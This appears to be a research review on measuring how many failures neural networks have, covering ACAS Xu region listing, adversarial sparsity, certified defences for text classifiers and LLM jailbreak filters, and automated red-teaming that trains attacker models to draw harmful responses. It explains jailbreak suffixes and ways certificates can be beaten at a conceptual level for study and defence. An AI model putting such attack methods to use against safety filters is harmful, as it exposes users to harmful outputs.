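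Listing all the safe regions is at least as hard as counting, because a complete list also gives the count. Marzari and colleagues' approximate method, ε-ProVe, uses random sampling instead of a verifier. It draws 3,500 random points in a region and labels the region safe if every point is safe, or unsafe if every point is a violation. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the test on both parts, until the regions reach a minimum size.

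On ACAS Xu network 2.1, ε-ProVe listed 2,462 safe regions in 27 seconds. They covered 97.47% of the input space, while random sampling estimated that 99.25% was safe. Across all the networks tested, the listed share was on average 1.27% below the reference value. The number of regions depends on how the program chooses its splits. Five splitting rules gave between 1,613 and 31,515 regions for the same network, so the count doesn't measure how many separate kinds of safe or unsafe behaviour the network has.

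With these settings, ε-ProVe guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of each listed region is safe. The remaining 0.5% may contain violations. For network 2.1, that allows violations in up to 0.49% of the whole input space, about two thirds of the total violation rate that sampling found. In practice the lists were much cleaner. An exact count on the 252 regions listed for one small network found violations in only two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. (Marzari and colleagues compare these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but their own setting allows ten times as much.)

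ε-ProVe can also miss a small unsafe area entirely, and an attacker needs only one input from it. If one input in 10,000 were unsafe, the first 3,500 samples would all be safe about 70% of the time, and ε-ProVe would then list the whole input space as one safe region.

The theorem behind ε-ProVe also gives a lower bound on how much of the true safe area the list covers, but for ACAS Xu this bound is never above zero. With five inputs and the 99.5% setting, the theorem requires the smallest box to be at least 0.35 wide in every direction. A bound above zero requires the safe area to divide into boxes at least three times that wide, or 1.05, but the whole input space is only 1 wide. The good coverage on ACAS Xu is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

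### Adversarial sparsity

None of these splitting methods can handle an ordinary image classifier. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture gives about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) instead measure how much freedom an attack needs to find a failure, which they call adversarial sparsity. It is unrelated to perturbation sparsity, which describes how few numbers a perturbation changes. They wanted such a measure because a defence could remove 99% of the failing perturbations around every picture and still have a robust accuracy of 0%.

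Adversarial sparsity is computed only from perturbations that use the whole budget, which in ℓ2 form the surface of a sphere. The evaluator picks a random direction and finds the smallest angle between it and a failing perturbation. Adversarial sparsity is the average of this angle over random directions. In the two-number example, the average is 65° at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 38° at a budget of 2. Robust accuracy is zero at both budgets, but failures are easier to reach at the larger one.

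In ℓ∞, using the whole budget means moving every colour value up or down by exactly ε, so there are 2³⁰⁷² possible perturbations, called corners. The evaluator picks a corner at random and frees its coordinates one at a time in random order. The attack can choose the signs of the freed coordinates while the rest stay fixed, and the process stops when some choice makes the model fail. The sparsity is the average number of free coordinates needed.

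Trying every possibility would take far too long, so Olivier and Raj use a constrained version of PGD. After each step, the ℓ∞ attack resets every fixed coordinate to its value at the random corner, and the ℓ2 attack rotates the perturbation back if it is outside the permitted angle. A binary search then finds the fewest free coordinates, or the smallest angle, at which the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds with 1,000 free coordinates, the search tries 500, then 750 if 500 fails. With 100 random directions, ten search steps per direction and 20 PGD steps per search step, one picture requires 20,000 gradient steps, or a few seconds on a small network. When PGD misses a failing perturbation, the search allows more freedom than necessary, so measured sparsity is usually too high.

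### From sparsity to a number of failures

If k failing perturbations are spread evenly at random over the ℓ∞ corners, Olivier and Raj prove that the expected sparsity satisfies

$$\frac{n-\log_2 k}{4}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{sparsity}]\ \le\ n-\log_2 k+\frac{e}{e-1}$$

For n = 3,072 and k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, this gives a range from 518 to about 2,074. By a rough calculation, the true value is about 2,072, close to the top of the range. Freeing m coordinates makes 2ᵐ corners available, and one corner in 2²⁰⁷² fails, so we can expect to find a failure once m reaches about 2,072.

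If failures were evenly spread, the sparsity of 56.8 that Olivier and Raj measured on an undefended network would mean that about one corner in 10¹⁷ fails, and the 277 for an adversarially trained one would mean one in 10⁸³. These figures depend heavily on that assumption. Olivier and Raj describe a model that fails whenever one particular colour value goes up, so half of all corners fail. Half the time, the random corner already has that value raised, and no coordinates need to be freed. Otherwise, the attack fails until that coordinate becomes free, which takes about 1,536 steps on average. The sparsity is therefore about 768, which under the even-spread formula would mean that only one corner in 10²³¹ fails. A model with a very large number of failures could thus look much better than one with very few.

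They also point out that failures come in patches of different sizes. Comparing two models by sparsity assumes their patches are about equally large, but they haven't measured the sizes. Adversarial sparsity is best read as a measure of how constrained an attack can be and still succeed, not as a count of failing perturbations.

Sparsity may also add less information to the robustness radius r than it seems to. If the decision boundary is flat and the input has thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the sine of the ℓ2 sparsity is roughly r/ε, where ε is the budget. At a budget of 0.5, the undefended network's sparsity of 0.180 radians would correspond to a radius of 0.09. Olivier and Raj argue that a model can have a small radius and still have high sparsity at large budgets. This is possible with a curved boundary, but they don't compare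 the two measures on their networks.

### What they found on robust models and broken defences

The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The ℓ2 sparsity is in radians.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Sparsity, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Sparsity, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 0.161 | 0% | 80.9 |
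| Feature squeezing (fewer colour levels) | 0% | 0.178 | 0% | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing (blurring) | 0% | 0.147 | 0% | 77.7 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 0% | 0.174 | 0% | 86.6 |
| Small network, adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.2% | 277 |
| Large network, adversarial training, extra data | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.9% | 213 |
| Large network, adversarial training, no extra data | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.8% | 202 |

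Adversarial training greatly raises sparsity, but among the robust networks, the one with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy has the lowest ℓ∞ sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that this is because they average sparsity only over the pictures on which the attack succeeds. Suppose a model has sparsities of 100, 200 and 300 on three vulnerable pictures. If the model becomes fully robust on the third, that picture drops out and the average falls from 200 to 150, although the model is no worse on any picture. Comparing robust models only on the pictures where all of them are vulnerable would avoid this problem.

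Stronger attacks have broken all three preprocessing defences, so their robust accuracy is no better than with no defence. None of them increased sparsity in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ JPEG compression raised it by 24.1 and smoothing by 20.9. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 20.9 and 18.7.) Olivier and Raj conclude that these two defences remove some failing perturbations and don't merely hide the gradient. That is plausible, but the attack had to use approximate gradients for smoothing, and a weaker attack would also raise measured sparsity. Both gains are small compared with those from adversarial training.

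Training on altered pictures also raised sparsity somewhat, even without adversarial training. The best method, RICAP, which pastes together pieces of several pictures, raised it to 0.272 in ℓ2 and 105 in ℓ∞, though robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

Sparsity is most useful when the budget is too large for robust accuracy to distinguish between models. As the ℓ2 budget grew, the accuracy of both an undefended network and an adversarially trained one fell to nearly zero, but their sparsities fell much more slowly. At large budgets, the trained network's sparsity was more than five times the undefended network's. Oddly, the trained network's sparsity has a local peak at 0.5, the budget used in training, so the network appears less robust at slightly smaller budgets. Olivier and Raj think that for some pictures, training removed failing perturbations that use the whole budget but left some that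 are slightly smaller. Their measure counts only perturbations that use the whole budget, but an attacker can also use the smaller ones.

### What random samples miss

The simplest way to estimate how common failures are is to try N random perturbations. If a fraction p of all perturbations fail, the probability that none of the N samples fails is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. An evaluator who sees no failure in N samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 1,000 samples the limit is 0.3%, and for a million it is 0.0003%.

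Sampling cannot prove that the failure rate is zero unless it covers the whole set. The even-spread formula suggests that one corner in 10¹⁷ fails for the undefended network. At that rate, a billion random corners have about one chance in 100 million of including a failure, yet gradient attacks break that network on every picture. Sampling works well for ACAS Xu because about 1% of its inputs are violations.

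*Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), which studies systems that feed a prediction into an optimiser, states the same limit in terms of sample size. An evaluator needs on the order of 1/ν samples to detect a violation rate of ν. Describing the violations takes many more, since a handful isn't enough to estimate their average or spread. At a rate of one in a million, collecting 100 violations would take about 100 million samples. The paper therefore looks for ways to sample violations directly, to show what a typical one looks like and which inputs predict it.

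*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* estimates the rate of rare failures in stages. The method starts from random perturbations, keeps those that come closest to causing an error, makes small random changes to them and repeats. If about a tenth of the samples get through each of six stages, the failure rate is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A few thousand samples per stage may be enough to estimate it. But because each stage keeps only the samples closest to causing an error, they can gather around one group of failures and miss another.

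### Probabilistic robustness

The failure rate is the right thing to measure when the disturbances come from sensor noise rather than an attacker. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) reports separate measures of whether a violation exists, how easily an attacker finds one, and how often an average user would encounter one.

Probabilistic robustness describes the average user's case. It is the probability that the model's prediction is still correct after a random perturbation, so it depends on how the perturbations are distributed. In the two-number example with an ℓ1 budget of 2, robust accuracy is zero, but probabilistic robustness is 83% if every point in the diamond is equally likely. Probabilistic robustness falls to 75% if the noise affects only u, with every value from −2 to 2 equally likely, and is 100% if the noise affects only v.

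*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained with 13 methods on seven image datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it, and also improved worst-case robustness. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images but were less robust in the worst case. However, Olivier and Raj cite a study by Robey and colleagues in which the two kinds of robustness were largely uncorrelated. Both findings can be true, because a training method can raise both measures on average even if the models that do best on one are not those that do best on the other.

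One training method in the benchmark comes close to using the size of the failing set directly. It runs PGD from several starting points, explores the decision boundary around the failures it finds, and trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region of other failures. Correcting that failure should remove more failures than correcting an isolated one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method combines the advantages of the other two approaches but takes longer to train.

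## Text and language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker who may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can choose among 50,000²⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁴. That is far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, but the search is still difficult because a token can't change by a small amount. This makes the gradient about as unreliable as it is for attacks that turn a pixel from black to white.

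The budget for text is usually a number of edited tokens, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a 20-token suffix can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking for a refusal and an explanation of the danger. A safety detector is then right to label the request safe, just as a digit classifier is right to answer 5 when someone has redrawn a 3 as a 5.

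### Certifying every combination of word swaps

If an attacker may only replace words with similar ones, a program can sometimes prove a classifier robust without checking every altered sentence. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) did this for classifiers that label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could choose from up to eight substitutes for each word and change every word at once. The median review had 10³¹ possible versions, and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹.

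Their method, interval bound propagation, records only the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network can take. Suppose a toy classifier gives each word a number and calls a review positive if the sum is above zero. In a three-word review, the options are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for the first word, 0.1 and −0.2 for the second, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for the third. The sum must lie between 0.4 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 and 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the classifier calls all 18 versions positive. The work grows with the sum of the option counts (3 + 2 + 3 = 8), while the number of versions grows with their product (3 × 2 × 3 = 18).

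A real network represents each word by a list of numbers, and the method passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. The bounds become loose because intervals don't show which quantities depend on the same word. If one neuron outputs z and another outputs −z, with z between 0 and 1, their sum is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

Jia and colleagues trained the network to keep its own bounds tight. On 1,000 reviews, their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under a genetic attack, which mixes and mutates candidate texts. Only eight reviews were left undecided, neither certified nor successfully attacked. Computing the certificates took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had a certified accuracy of 0.1%, although its accuracy under the attack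 was 7.9%. Training for tight bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

After this training, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or didn't succeed, so letting it change many more words would have exposed few new failures. On the ordinary network, the attack sometimes had to change many words to succeed.

The certificate depends on a careful choice of substitutes. Jia and colleagues allowed only one swap per word, because a chain of swaps moves away from the original meaning. When they linked every word to its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included both "good" and "terrible".

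Interval bounds have also been hard to extend to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no figure for them on BERT, a much deeper language model, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. It reports 76.45% certified robustness on IMDB with a different technique.

### Erase-and-check

A filter that screens prompts for a language model faces a larger set of edits, because an attacker can add any tokens. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) certified such a filter against added text with a procedure called erase-and-check. It runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened copies of it, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

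Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens to a harmful request that the filter recognises. Deleting the last 20 tokens restores the original request, whichever of the 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes the attacker chose, and the filter flags it. The defender therefore only has to guess where the added tokens are. The table gives the number of checks for a received prompt of 100 tokens. The attacker may have added up to 20 tokens per block, or 20 in total in the last row.

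| Where the added tokens may be | What the procedure deletes | Filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 1,811 |
| In two blocks anywhere | Every block and every pair of blocks | At most 1.64 million |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

If an attacker can add at most d tokens and the prompt is n tokens long, the number of checks grows in proportion to d for a suffix and roughly as nᵈ for scattered tokens. For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt when deleting up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Their prompts must have been short, because deleting up to six tokens from a 100-token prompt requires about 1.3 billion checks.

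The certificate covers only additions to harmful prompts that the filter already detects, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the request so that the filter misses it. Certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on the original harmful prompts, which was 92% for a filter based on the language model Llama 2 and 100% for a smaller, specially trained classifier. The 100% comes from 120 test prompts, so by the sampling rule given earlier, the classifier could miss up to about 2.5% of similar prompts.

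A filter that flagged every prompt would also have a perfect certificate, so accuracy on safe prompts matters just as much. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Its accuracy fell faster when the procedure had to erase blocks from the middle, because this takes more checks and each one can raise a false alarm.

### Later certificates

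Later methods also cover changes to the original words, but usually only a few of them. Chen and colleagues analyse detectors that average their verdict over randomly altered copies of a prompt. In the simplest version, the program hides each token with probability β. If the detector flags such copies of a harmful prompt with probability p, then after an attacker replaces any d tokens it still flags them with probability at least

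$$p-(1-\beta^d)$$

This is because the program hides all d replaced tokens with probability βᵈ, in which case the detector receives the same input as it would without the attack. Suppose β is 0.9 and the detector must flag more than half the copies. Even a detector with p = 1 is certified for at most six replacements, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Hiding more tokens would raise this limit but leave the detector with less text, and at 0.9 it already receives only a tenth of the prompt.

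Replacing tokens at random instead of hiding them gives a bound at least as good. This way, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against 2.02 token replacements on average, and one based on Llama 3 against 6.41 when the attacker could change only a suffix. Attacks give a rather loose upper bound on robustness. When attacked with a suffix of 20 tokens, the randomised defences still appeared more than 60% robust, but Chen and colleagues expect their true robustness to be quite low because a suffix that long can change the meaning.

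Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show the model a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens and take a majority vote over many such samples. They fine-tune the model on these incomplete prompts so that it copes better with missing words. Their certificate uses the condition

$$p_A-p_B>1-2P_0$$

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the leading and other labels, and P₀ is the probability that a sample contains no altered token.

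This condition appears to be too lenient. With 100 tokens, ten shown at a time and a vote of 95% to 5%, it certifies robustness to 24 altered tokens. But about 94% of the samples would then contain an altered token, and an attacker who controlled the votes on those samples would easily win. If the result must hold even when the attacker controls every sample with an altered token, the radius is five tokens. The measured fall in one attack's success rate, from 84.2% to 1.2%, doesn't depend on the formula, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

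Another way to get a stronger guarantee is to assume more about the attack. SmoothLLM is a defence that alters random characters in several copies of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with one that allows a small probability of success, estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but success rates might decline differently for a new kind of attack.

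### Rewarding variety in automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. To automate it for language models, developers often use reinforcement learning to train another language model to write prompts that draw harmful responses. There is usually no original input or distance limit, so the perturbation set is effectively all possible prompts. Developers want to find many kinds of failure so they can fix them, but an attacker model rewarded only for success may keep repeating one kind of attack once it works.

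*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measured how the variety of attacks changed under a reward for success alone. For each harmful request, it converted eight attacks into embeddings (lists of numbers meant to place similar texts close together) and averaged the distances between them. After 24 updates, the average distance had fallen to between 0.60 and 0.64 of its starting value in three runs, while the success rate of the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. The study had no comparison run with a reward for variety, so it doesn't show how much such a reward would have lowered the success rate.

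*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds variety to the objective in two ways:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)\Big]$$

R(y) measures how harmful the response y is. The next term keeps the attacker π close to a reference model so that its prompts remain sensible. The λ_E term is an entropy bonus like the one in the image attacks described earlier, and it rewards prompts x that the attacker was unlikely to write. The Bᵢ terms reward novelty, measured by how few word sequences a prompt shares with earlier ones and how far its embedding is from theirs.

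Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, say that this method and a related one that samples prompts in proportion to their reward increased variety but lowered the success rate. They also object that two prompts can have different wording or distant embeddings and still use the same strategy to draw out the same kind of harmful response.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested curiosity-driven red-teaming as a baseline, comparing each prompt with those from the last ten batches. The paper's own method kept a high cumulative success rate, which counts the best attack found so far for each goal. This measure suits someone who needs one example of each failure, but it gives little information about how much variety lowers the success rate of individual attempts, because it can stay high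 even if most later attempts fail.

Wang and colleagues define variety by categories instead. Their grid has 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack, which makes 154 cells. During training, the program picks a cell and asks an attacker model for a prompt that belongs in it. The reward is the average over responses of

$$p(\text{harm category})\times p(\text{style})\times \text{harmfulness score}$$

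where judge models supply all three numbers. If they give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36, so a harmful response earns much less when the prompt is in the wrong style. Four attackers specialise in different styles, and the program keeps successful prompts from each cell as training material so that one productive cell can't crowd out the rest.

Coverage is the share of cells with at least one prompt, and the QD-Score (for quality and diversity) adds up the harmfulness of the best prompt in each cell. The reported gains over earlier methods are 27.63% for coverage and 25.97% for the QD-Score. If both are relative gains over the same baseline, the average score per filled cell fell by only about 1%, which suggests that the extra variety barely reduced the harmfulness of the best prompts. Neither score measures the success rate of a typical attempt, because both use only the best prompt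 in each cell. As defined, coverage also counts a cell whose best prompt barely produced a harmful response.

Researchers using a grid must choose its categories in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by grouping prompts according to how compatible their texts are and breeding new prompts within connected groups. Its objective has no quality-diversity score. Researchers must still choose the compatibility rule, and the number of groups depends on it.

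### Why a variety score is not coverage

Different measures of variety can give conflicting results for the same attackers. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, two runs kept almost the same embedding spread, 0.64 and 0.62 of the original. But a single family of strategies produced 79% of one run's successes in training, while the other run's largest family produced only 32%. Attacks also grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the spread fell less, to between 0.67 and 0.72 of the original. Nobody counted the strategies by hand, so it is unclear which measure was most accurate.

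A coverage score based on categories depends on how the evaluator defines them. Suppose an attacker succeeds with five of the 11 styles in every one of the 14 harm categories, which covers 70 of 154 combinations, or 45%. If the evaluator merges the styles into five broader ones, each containing one that worked, the same prompts cover all 70 combinations. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a coverage score that counts how many of six threat categories an attack has activated, so six successful prompts could earn full marks. Both scores divide by a number the evaluator chose, and the total number of failures the model has is unknown.

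For the same reason, a red team that finds no new problems hasn't shown that few remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an absence of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that results can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

To estimate something close to the missing denominator, an evaluator has to test differently. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. It builds on an old method for estimating how many animals belong to undiscovered species. If 60 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 60/3,000, or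 2%. The paper's version gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing.

The method requires a rule for what counts as a new kind of failure. Its inputs must also come from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs in a known way. In a test on recorded sessions with coding agents, Li and colleagues used a language model to describe each failure and grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. Bringing the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Broader categories would probably have reduced that number without any improvement in the agents' behavior.

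Automated red-teaming doesn't meet the sampling condition, because it draws prompts from an attacker model that keeps changing to find more failures.
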